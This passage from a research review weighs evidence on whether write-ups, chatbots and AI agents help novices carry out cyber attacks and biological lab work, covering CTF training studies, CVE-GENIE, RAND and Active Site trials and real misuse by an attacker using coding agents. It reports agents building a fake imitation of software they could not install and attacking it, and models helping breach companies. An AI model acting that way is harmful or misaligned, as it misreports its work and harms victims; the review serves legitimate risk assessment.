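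They then dropped the fixed procedure and spent another 2,000 hours on the 166 failures, debugging, reading source code and trying different operating systems. This raised the number of successes to 353 (95.9%). The table compares how often the reports lacked each kind of information with how often that gap caused a failure.

| Information | Missing from the reports (of 368) | Cases where it caused the failure |
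|---|---|---|
| How to use the proof of concept | 97 | 74 |
| Installation options | 350 | 43 |
| The proof of concept itself | 43 | 38 |
| Software settings | 323 | 6 |
| Operating system | 84 | 4 |
| Software version | 1 | 1 |
| How to confirm success | 132 | 0 |

(The last column adds up to more than the 151 flaws that the analysts recovered, so some flaws probably had more than one problem.)

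Nearly every report left out the installation options, but the standard ones usually worked. Far fewer reports left out instructions for using the proof of concept, yet their absence was the most common obstacle. An analyst might have a file that should cause a crash without knowing that it first had to go through another program.

The published material could also be wrong. The analysts repaired errors in 33 proofs of concept. Some needed only a small correction, while others lacked files that took days or weeks to find or rebuild.

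Much of the missing information was written down elsewhere. Of the 74 cases in which the analysts had to work out how to use the proof of concept, they solved 68 by reading reports of similar flaws, usually in different software. They fixed 31 of the 38 proof-of-concept problems the same way. The analysts still had to notice that a report about one program was relevant to another. Other reports helped less with installation problems, which they solved mainly by debugging.

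If the program didn't crash, they often couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the operating system, the installation or the proof of concept. Mu and colleagues also asked 43 security professionals how they would recover missing information. The most popular answer, with 35 votes, was to test and change the proof of concept, and 30 people would guess from experience. Only 18 would ask friends or colleagues, although such contact is central to Collins's account of tacit knowledge.

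### Agents doing the same job

Ullah and colleagues automated this work with CVE-GENIE, a system of several AI agents. One summarises the published information, and others install the vulnerable software, write an exploit and write a program that checks whether the exploit worked. Separate "critic" agents review the results. The system used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and all the flaws became public after those models' training data ended.

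CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51%) in up to three tries, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. These flaws were of many types, so the result isn't directly comparable with the human analysts' 54.9%. The system reproduced 73% of flaws in libraries and frameworks, 18% in desktop applications, and one of 13 (8%) in blockchain and financial software.

In 231 of the 428 cases, the advisory contained no proof of concept. Mu and colleagues' fixed procedure would have counted these as failures unless another source supplied one. The paper's figures are inconsistent on whether a published proof of concept helped. Its totals imply success rates of about 46% with a proof of concept and 56% without, but its breakdown of the 25 most common types of flaw implies 56% with and 43% without.

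The researchers also took 15 flaws that the system reproduced reliably, then removed either documents or parts of the system.

| What the agents had | Flaws reproduced (of 15) |
|---|---|
| All documents and the full system | 15 |
| No advisory or proof of concept | 11 |
| No copy of the repair | 10 |
| Only the short description | 9 |
| All documents, but no chance to revise after feedback | 5 |
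| All documents, but one agent doing everything | 0 |

Agents that could revise their work did better with one short description than agents that had all the documents but could not revise. The flaws were few and relatively easy, though, and the zero in the last row reflects the models of the time. General coding agents have since done well on web challenges without dividing up the work this way.

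One document can also substitute for another. In one case without the advisory, the agents found a test the software's developers had written to check their fix, and it closely resembled the missing proof of concept.

Much of the difficulty was getting the vulnerable software to run. Advisories don't explain how to do this, and the projects' own instructions were often incomplete or wrong. The agents never managed to install one discussion forum program, because its instructions were on an external site they could not reach. Some agents that failed to install a program built a simplified imitation and attacked that. Someone attacking a live company doesn't need to install the software, because the company already has, though they may want a copy to practise on.

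### Training on write-ups and on practice

A document can help a reader with one attack without making them better at the next. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (*Cyber-Zero*, 2025) turned 6,188 write-ups into imaginary work sessions to find out whether write-ups can teach a more general skill. When a model wrote a whole session at once, it tended to go straight to the answer, leaving out the exploration and corrected mistakes found in real work.

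The researchers therefore had the AI model DeepSeek-V3 play both a competitor and the computer. As the competitor, it could not see the write-up and was told to make mistakes on purpose. As the computer, it could see the write-up, and it invented a plausible response to each command and gave a small hint when the competitor got stuck. The researchers kept only sessions that ended with the correct flag, and trained several smaller models to imitate 9,464 of them.

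The trained models then attempted real challenges. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, with the share of failures that the training removed.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high-school level) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 48% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university level) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 9% |
| Cybench (professional level) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 13% |

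Practice built from text, with no real computer to attack, improved performance on real systems. Failures fell by nearly half on the easiest challenges but by only about a tenth on the harder ones.

The trained models may have learned from DeepSeek-V3's way of working as well as from the write-ups. The variety of challenges seems to have mattered. A smaller model trained on a tenth of the challenges scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below the 60.4% it scored without training. Trained on all of them, it scored 73.6%, but it also had far more material to learn from.

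Using three sessions per write-up instead of one also raised the smaller model's success rate on the university-level challenges from 5.7% to 9.9%. A write-up usually describes one route to a solution, and a model may learn more from seeing several.

In a second study, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues replaced the imaginary computer with real practice systems. They built 658 working challenges from a university's teaching archive. Two AI models solved 274 of them, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models on 486 of the successful sessions. Qwen3-32B's success rate across the three benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, compared with 33.4% after training on the imaginary sessions. This study used about a twentieth as many sessions, though the two sets also differed in one of the models that produced them.

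Write-ups also contributed to this result. The researchers found relevant write-ups for 150 of the challenges and gave them to the models as hints, which raised the number of successes by up to 64%. They removed the hints before using the sessions for training. A human player's published solution could therefore help one model solve a challenge and indirectly help train another.

The trained model in each study imitated sessions that ended in success and didn't learn from its own failures. The only mistakes in those sessions were ones that didn't stop the competitor from solving the challenge. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) also describes the risk that training and test challenges come from the same competitions. Zhuo and colleagues excluded write-ups from the benchmarks' competitions, and for CTF-Dojo they removed challenges that were also in the benchmarks. The original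 Qwen3 models could still have been trained on some of the solutions earlier.

### When more instructions hardly help

If agents failed mainly because they lacked instructions, giving them more should clearly help. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses an experiment in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 CTF challenges with four different amounts of written procedure. The agent tried each challenge three times with each amount, for a total of 180 runs, using the same model and tools throughout.

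| Written procedure | Length in tokens | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) | 20.1 min |
| Lessons from earlier debugging sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) | 19.1 min |
| Step-by-step templates for types of flaw | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) | 18.5 min |
| Lessons, templates and guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) | 17.1 min |

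The agent succeeded more often as the instructions got longer, but the differences could easily be due to chance. If the instructions made no difference, results at least this uneven across the four groups would occur about 71% of the time (*p* = 0.71). A test for a steady upward trend gave *p* = 0.25, and the differences in time were not significant either (*p* = 0.77).

The longest instructions improved results by 8.9 percentage points over the shortest, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.8 to +24.6. That range includes both zero and 16.2 points, the average gain from expert instructions in SkillsBench, the set of varied tasks described earlier.

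The debugging lessons are particularly relevant because they came from experience that write-ups tend to leave out. They added only two successes in 45 runs, and in one task they may have done harm. In that task, the agent had to work out a secret from how long a program took to respond. It failed all three times with only the tool descriptions, succeeded twice with the templates, and succeeded once with everything, including the lessons. Chacko and colleagues report that the lessons led it towards a technique that didn't suit the task. Three runs are too few to establish this, but Ryle might have expected it when a reader can't tell when a maxim applies.

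### Feedback as a substitute for instructions

Chacko and colleagues explain the small gain with a "feedback-bandwidth hypothesis". They suggest that the better the feedback an agent gets from its environment, the less it benefits from written procedure. Good feedback in this sense has three properties:

- The same action always produces the same result.
- The result arrives in an exact, structured format.
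- It arrives soon enough for the agent to change course.

The agent in this experiment had all of these. Its tools returned data in fixed fields, and it could find out within seconds whether an exploit had worked. Telling an agent to check an address before using it adds little if a wrong address immediately produces a clear error.

In SkillsBench, expert instructions raised success by 51.9 percentage points in healthcare and 41.9 in manufacturing, but only 4.5 in software engineering. The gap may be smaller in software because an agent can often run a program and see what happens. But the fields differ in other ways too. For example, models have probably read much more about software than about hospital procedures, and so need less instruction.

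The hypothesis leads to testable predictions. Instructions should help more if the agent gets raw text from its tools instead of structured data, or if it learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. Instructions that supply something the environment can't reveal, such as a field's conventions, should help, while instructions that contradict the feedback should hurt performance. Chacko and colleagues say that existing benchmarks test none of these predictions.

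The results from CVE-GENIE loosely fit the hypothesis, since its agents did worse without feedback than without documents. But some of that feedback came from other AI models, which can be mistaken.

A simpler explanation for the small gain is a ceiling effect. The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs with hardly any instructions, so fuller instructions could prevent at most ten failures. The fullest instructions prevented four of them, or 40%, which is a larger share than in any of the earlier experiments with descriptions of flaws, except the one by Fang and colleagues.

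The experiment was also small. If full instructions raise success from 77.8% to 86.7%, comparing 45 runs with 45 would detect the difference only about one time in five. The researchers would need roughly 285 runs of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't claim to have shown that instructions have no effect. A better test would use harder challenges and vary the quality of feedback separately from the amount of instruction.

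Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have learned much of the instructions' content from public text in its training data. If so, the instructions would have added little, regardless of the kind of feedback.

If the hypothesis is right, the result may not apply to real attacks, where feedback is often poor. Tidemark's message that it could not complete the request has at least four possible explanations. Written advice about that message would probably help the tester more than similar advice would in a CTF challenge with exact error reports.

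### Unwritten, unwritable or recoverable

Most of the know-how missing from reports of flaws seems to be unwritten but recoverable by trial and error. Mu and colleagues' analysts reproduced 151 of the 166 flaws for which the reports and obvious defaults had not been enough. They then completed the reports and published working setups, which shows that the missing know-how could be written down. Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational tacit knowledge. The 15 remaining flaws are weak evidence that some know-how can't be written down, since some reports contained misleading claims.

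Recovering the missing know-how still takes skill. The second round took about 13 hours for each flaw recovered and relied on experts to judge which other reports were relevant and what to try next. Nobody has shown that this judgement can be written down in full. The training experiments suggest that a model can acquire some of it from write-ups and practice, but Qwen3-32B still failed more than four out of five professional-level challenges after training. An assessor should therefore treat a gap in the published instructions as a delay, which will be shorter for attackers with more skill and better feedback.

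Trial and error also requires a system to test on. Mu and colleagues' analysts and CVE-GENIE worked on their own copies of the software, which they could crash as often as they liked. With a copy of Tidemark, the tester could probably work out most of what the advisory leaves out about the program, but not where this company keeps its documents. That location is easy to write down, but she can learn it only from the company's own system, where a failed attempt may alert someone.

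## Whether chatbot advice lets novices carry out attacks

A chatbot can supply much of the know-how that a published advisory leaves out, when somebody needs it. Suppose a man with no security training tells a chatbot that Tidemark, the fictional document service, could not complete his request. The chatbot can list the likely causes and suggest a test for each. But he has to run the tests himself, and the chatbot has only his account of the results.

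Researchers can measure how much chatbot advice helps novices by giving it to some, withholding it from others and comparing their success rates. An assessor needs the rates themselves as well as the difference, because a gain of ten percentage points could take novices from never succeeding to succeeding one time in ten, or from usually succeeding to nearly always succeeding.

### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

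The most direct evidence comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial that the think tank RAND ran for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

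The challenges formed three attack chains. The estimated gains in completion rates from AI access were generally not statistically significant at any skill level. Nearly everybody failed the harder chains, with or without AI, although they had eight hours to work on them. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

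A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Suppose half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and 20% of those without AI finished the easiest chain. An 18-point gain would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +38 points, and in a trial of this size, a real 18-point gain would fail to reach significance more than half the time.

The finding that novices gained more than technical participants is even less certain. If half of the technical participants finished without AI, the interval for the 13-point difference between the two gains would run from about −17 to +43 points.

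Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains, so those results are weak evidence about uplift but better evidence about the success rate. If, say, two of 78 people with AI had completed a chain, the true rate for people like them would very probably be below 10%. Advice from the chatbots of 2025 was clearly not enough for most people to complete those chains.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This help can be substantial but hardly affect how many people finish. Suppose a chain has five steps, and a novice has a 40% chance of completing the first and a 50% chance of completing each of the others. The novice's chance of finishing the chain is 2.5%. If a chatbot raises the first chance to 70% and changes nothing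 else, the chance of finishing rises to only 4.4%.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, including their times would understate how much AI speeds novices up.

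Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore tested chatbots with their safeguards in place, and a novice using a model that never refused might have got further. Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* also found no significant uplift in 2024, but it tested Llama 3 405B, which is several generations old.

### Smaller tasks and partial progress

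An experiment is more likely to detect help with early steps if it gives credit for partial progress. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied script kiddies, low-skilled attackers who take easy opportunities. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight attack tasks, either with code from mid-2025 AI models or with only the internet. With the code, they got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks.

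A second analysis calculated the effect for each task separately and then combined the results. It estimated a 59% probability that a random person with the code would outperform a random person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the difference could be due to chance. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were too few for this analysis.

Completing an extra step is also different from completing an attack, a distinction that matters in biology trials too. Because the researchers had divided each task into steps beforehand, the experiment provides little evidence about whether novices could have planned the attacks.

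The weaker participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this improvement could be chance, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without help.

### Help with understanding a program

Novices gained much more in a study of reverse engineering. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, researchers from Arizona State University, the University of Padua and the research school EURECOM recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. Each person worked on one program with a language model and another without it. With the model, novices understood programs at nearly twice their usual rate, which brought them up to the experts' speed. Experts' overall rate did not improve significantly, although they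 dealt with well-known algorithms two to three times faster.

This result doesn't contradict RAND's, because the researchers measured how fast people understood a program, not whether they could attack it. The model was also built into the reverse-engineering tool, with functions for summarising code and renaming its parts, so a novice did not have to work out what to copy into a chat window.

In about 20% of sessions, participants pursued a false idea from the model, such as a nonexistent flaw, and spent up to twice as long as they otherwise would have. Experts often followed these false leads too. Asking the model to find vulnerabilities, the function an attacker would most want, was the only use associated with worse understanding.

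Participants with the model also produced about 66% more names, comments and other notes on the code. Only the notes people wrote themselves were associated with better understanding. EURECOM's account suggests that naming things is part of thinking about them. People who already understood the code may also have found its parts easier to name.

### One novice over several months

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single novice for almost a year, an undergraduate who was one of the paper's two authors. She had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems but none in penetration testing. She used Cybersecurity AI, a scaffold for agents, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. After practising on beginners' challenges, she attempted five from an Austrian competition. The table compares her with people who had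 attempted the same challenges the year before.

| Type of challenge | Her time | Others' average time | Approaches she tried | Others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a feedback service | 7 h | 1.8 h | 19 | 4.4 |
| Web application | 1 h | 0.8 h | 5 | 1.7 |
| Decoding a text message | 1 h | 2.3 h | 5 | 2.7 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 h | 7.7 h | 10 | 5.0 |
| Cryptography | Unsolved after 10 h | 3.3 h | 20 | 2.3 |

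She solved four of the five, but the comparison with the others is rough because they reported their own times in a voluntary survey, and some challenges had only four respondents. Her engineering background probably also helped her learn faster than most novices would.

She said that not knowing "how and where to start" had held her back before the study, which matches RAND's finding about first steps. The agents gave her an overview of possible approaches and a sequence of tasks, but they were less useful when an exploit needed debugging. In the challenge that took her seven hours, the scaffold could not use the debugger properly, so she had to calculate a memory offset by hand.

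### How people use the advice

Researchers can use chat logs to see why advice so often fails to produce a finished attack. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied a 24-hour CTF competition at a university, with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never competed in a CTF. The researchers gave them a Claude-based assistant and collected 2,299 messages.

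Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice, they most often gave it the entire challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, they usually ran it immediately and sent back the result, typically within 23 seconds. They rejected under 1% of the commands after looking at them. The person who wrote the challenges read some of the logs and thought that participants were just passing messages between the AI and the computer, without judging the steps themselves.

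The best players told the model what they suspected and passed on the error messages and results that mattered. One high-scoring team told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Less skilled players gave much less context, and if their first message left out something important, they could spend a long time on an approach that would never work.

A novice may not know which details to give a chatbot. If Tidemark's preview feature is missing, a tester who knows the program might mention that, but the man with no training would not, because he doesn't know the feature should be there. One participant without any CTF experience said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask. This participant used the assistant mainly to learn, asked a lot of questions, and had the second-highest score among the complete beginners.

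Other beginners kept asking for a solution to the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues say that this worked less often than beginners' usual attempts, but they define the 13% they cite as a share of attempts that failed.

People with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for people with less. The logs of inexperienced AI users also contained 91% of the refusals. Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge.

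There are two problems with that conclusion. The researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so their AI experts also had practice at security challenges. They also report that 64% of people with low CTF expertise and high AI expertise had intermediate to high scores, but other counts in the paper imply there were only three such people.

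### RAND's retest with agents

RAND later gave its challenges to AI agents. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only to work around hung processes.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. They do not report any novices in the retest, so this is an inference from how simple the prompts were. It seems reasonable, since a novice could type the same prompts, but a novice might wait for hours on a hung process without realising anything was wrong.

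The times and costs may also be too low, because at least once a model used progress another model had already made on the same target.

The retest differed from the trial in at least two important ways. Its models were newer, and they acted as agents instead of advising a person. The two studies alone therefore can't show which change mattered more. RAND could find out by giving the 2026 models to a new group of novices as chatbots and running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges. The second test would need no new participants and would probably be cheap.

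### The same models without people in between

Tang and colleagues ran a similar test at their competition. They gave the 17 challenges to agents built on the same Claude models that participants could consult through the assistant. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge. The table shows how many challenges each combination of scaffold and model solved.

| Scaffold | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
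|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU's CTF agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench's CTF agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $96. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have shared third place. Models from 2025 acting on their own could therefore beat most of the teams in this competition, even though many of the competitors had the same models advising them. This is good evidence that the people often limited the result.

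But removing people from the process was not enough to ensure success. Every agent built on Haiku 3.5 solved at most three challenges, as did Cybench's agent with Sonnet 4.5. Tang and colleagues attribute the weak results of the two CTF agents largely to rigid tools. For example, neither could properly handle a web session that required several exchanges. The better agents could run ordinary commands and install whatever they needed.

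The comparison with people was not controlled. The developers of the proprietary agent ran it themselves, and for Claude Code the researchers reported the best result from several sets of instructions. Agents could also run commands directly, so they had better access to the target and did not have to wait for a human partner.

Both studies included Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed RAND's harder chains with help from 2025 chatbots, but agents that used Opus 4.1 and had suitable tools solved around half of the competition's challenges. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but an agent built on Opus 4.1 might well have done better on RAND's chains than the people who got advice from the model.

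### A company's comparison of teams

The training company Hack The Box held a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025. Its report for security executives, *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*.

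This difference does not measure uplift, because the teams were not randomly assigned. Teams that take the trouble to connect an agent are probably more committed than average, and may be more skilled.

Accounts of the same data also differ on who benefited. Help Net Security reports that AI teams had the largest advantage among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The accounts may differ partly because they measure skill differently. A team's rank is based on its competition results, which include its agent's help, so a low rank doesn't show that its members were novices.

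### What an agent takes over

Advice leaves most of the execution to the novice, while an agent takes over much of it.

| Part of the work | With a chatbot, the novice has to | With an agent, the novice has to |
|---|---|---|
| Getting started | Set up the tools and ask the right questions | Install the agent and describe the goal |
| Running commands | Copy them and correct them for this machine | Let the agent run them |
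| Reading output | Choose what to report, and notice what is missing | Check the agent's claims, if at all |
| Debugging | Run each test and describe what happened | Deal with problems outside the agent's control |
| Keeping a plan | Remember earlier results and abandon dead ends | Notice when the agent is stuck |
| Choosing targets and avoiding arrest | Do it alone or with advice | Do it alone or with advice |

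An agent's user can still need expertise to help with the problems it fails to solve. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the proprietary agent to return to the five challenges it had failed, this time with human help. It solved two more, which would have put it in first place. In one, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code. A novice could have supplied the file, but might not have known that the challenge could be solved without running the program.

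### Low-skilled attackers in practice

Real attackers already use AI for work they may not be able to do themselves. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled used about 20, so the number of techniques someone uses is no longer a good sign of skill.

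But attackers who used a technique did not necessarily succeed with it. Two-thirds of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. The study also covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and had enough detail about.

*Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) provides better evidence of success. Researchers at the security firm OALABS obtained over 1,000 sessions in which one man used Claude Code and Codex to attack companies. He often gave only vague orders, such as "recon this". The agents researched a company's exposed services, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and ran exploits, and collected data. The sessions record breaches of at least 14 companies.

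This attacker seems to have delegated to agents the debugging and adapting that the FortiGate attacker described by AWS could not do. The number of companies the agents failed to breach is unknown, so the 14 breaches don't give a success rate. Vague orders are also imperfect evidence of low skill, since a skilled person might be equally brief with an agent that works well.

His other mistakes make it more likely that he was inexperienced. He ran the agents on someone else's server, and the owner discovered the intrusion and copied the attacker's entire working directory, including the logs. In one session, he had asked Claude to help edit his CV, which gave his full name and education. The logs do not confirm that he made money from the stolen data.

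## The tacit-knowledge argument about biological weapons

A novice who hands a cyber attack to an agent no longer has to type the commands. In a biology laboratory, somebody usually still has to handle the materials. Some arms control scholars argue that the skill this takes keeps most people from making a biological weapon. Their argument has three premises:

- Published protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, leave out skills that scientists learn at the bench.
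- People learn those skills through practice and from colleagues.
- Nobody can make a biological weapon without them.

So information alone doesn't give anyone a weapon. The argument is strongest if nobody can put these skills into words. It is weaker if experts just haven't written them down, because a chatbot might supply them or somebody practising alone might work them out.

Some working scientists describe their own jobs similarly. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with 12 people who do hands-on laboratory or field work in areas such as nuclear fusion and biochemistry. It identifies three barriers to using AI, one of which is that AI can't match human tacit knowledge. The interviews are evidence of what experts believe about their skills, but they don't show how long a novice would need to learn enough of them.

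### From nuclear to biological weapons

An early version of the argument concerned nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing these weapons. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work instead of copying it.

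Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This leaves open whether such knowledge could eventually be written down, and so whether the need for it is a permanent obstacle to building weapons.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a determined state can overcome a lack of tacit knowledge. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, lists five countries that had mastered the bomb after the United States. Those countries had far more time, money and staff than a terrorist group would.

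Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied similar reasoning to biological weapons, using the histories of state and terrorist programmes. In one well-known case, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s but never caused mass casualties with them. A lack of bench skills could explain this, but so could poor organisation or unsuitable materials, and researchers can rarely separate these causes using a case history. Cases from before chatbots also can't show what an AI model would have changed.

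Skill may matter more in biology than in nuclear physics because fewer other barriers exist. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments can control the fissile material a nuclear weapon needs. Biological threats start from naturally abundant materials and common equipment, so lack of skill is one of the main things that stop novices.

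### Can an AI model supply the missing know-how?

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments of AI models create a false sense of security by relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, they define tacit knowledge as know-how that people can't easily articulate. They break it down into separate capabilities and argue that AI models could put guidance on each into words. On this definition, know-how stops being tacit once somebody states it.

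Brent and McKelvey offer two main pieces of evidence. The first is the case of a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who used the internet to teach himself to make an explosive. Written instructions were not enough for him either, since he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong. But he did this without an experienced colleague, which counts against the premise that people need one.

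The case doesn't show that AI adds anything, because he succeeded without it. It is also a single success, chosen with hindsight, and people who try such things and give up leave fewer records. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory procedures used with animal viruses. Even if they are right, someone good at chemical synthesis may struggle to keep living cells healthy for weeks.

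As their second piece of evidence, they report that three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gave accurate guidance in conversations about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. These conversations show that the models could describe much of the procedure, but not that a novice could follow the description in a lab.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) takes the view that Brent and McKelvey dispute. It concludes that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what internet access already allowed. It adds that information is only one part of a chain that also includes physical testing and release. The two papers disagree mainly about how much a person can do with better instructions, which can't be determined without watching people in a laboratory.

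### A trial with 153 novices

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest such trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and gave the other 77 AI models as well. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers switched off so that these filters would not limit the help participants got.

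The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from a genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

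| Task | Completed with AI | Completed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The gain in growing cells came closest (*p* = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded at it about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gain was significant, with 80% succeeding with AI and 63% without it. That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and AI may have affected who stayed.

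AI seemed to help people get further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Aguirre and colleagues saw a similar pattern in RAND's cyber trial, where AI helped novices most with the first questions.

### What the null result excludes

So few people completed all three tasks that one or two more completions could have reversed the result. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

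Hong and colleagues expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a group of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people should have finished, and it would have been extremely unlikely for only four to do so. The trial rules out an effect as large as the forecasters expected, at least for these people, tasks and models.

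The trial could easily have missed smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance of detection would be 73% if AI tripled the odds, which would raise the completion rate to about 17%.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this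 analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so its results are weaker evidence than those of a planned test.

The ratio also has an upper limit. Since 55% of people grew cells successfully without AI, even a perfect assistant could only have made success 1.8 times as likely. The completion rate has no such limit. With AI it was four out of 77, so the true rate for people like these was very probably below 13%.

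However, an attacker may be more capable than the average participant. In the group without AI, 12% produced the virus and 18% assembled the DNA. If those successes had been independent, about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% completed all three core tasks. Evidently the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, so a few novices were much more capable than the rest.

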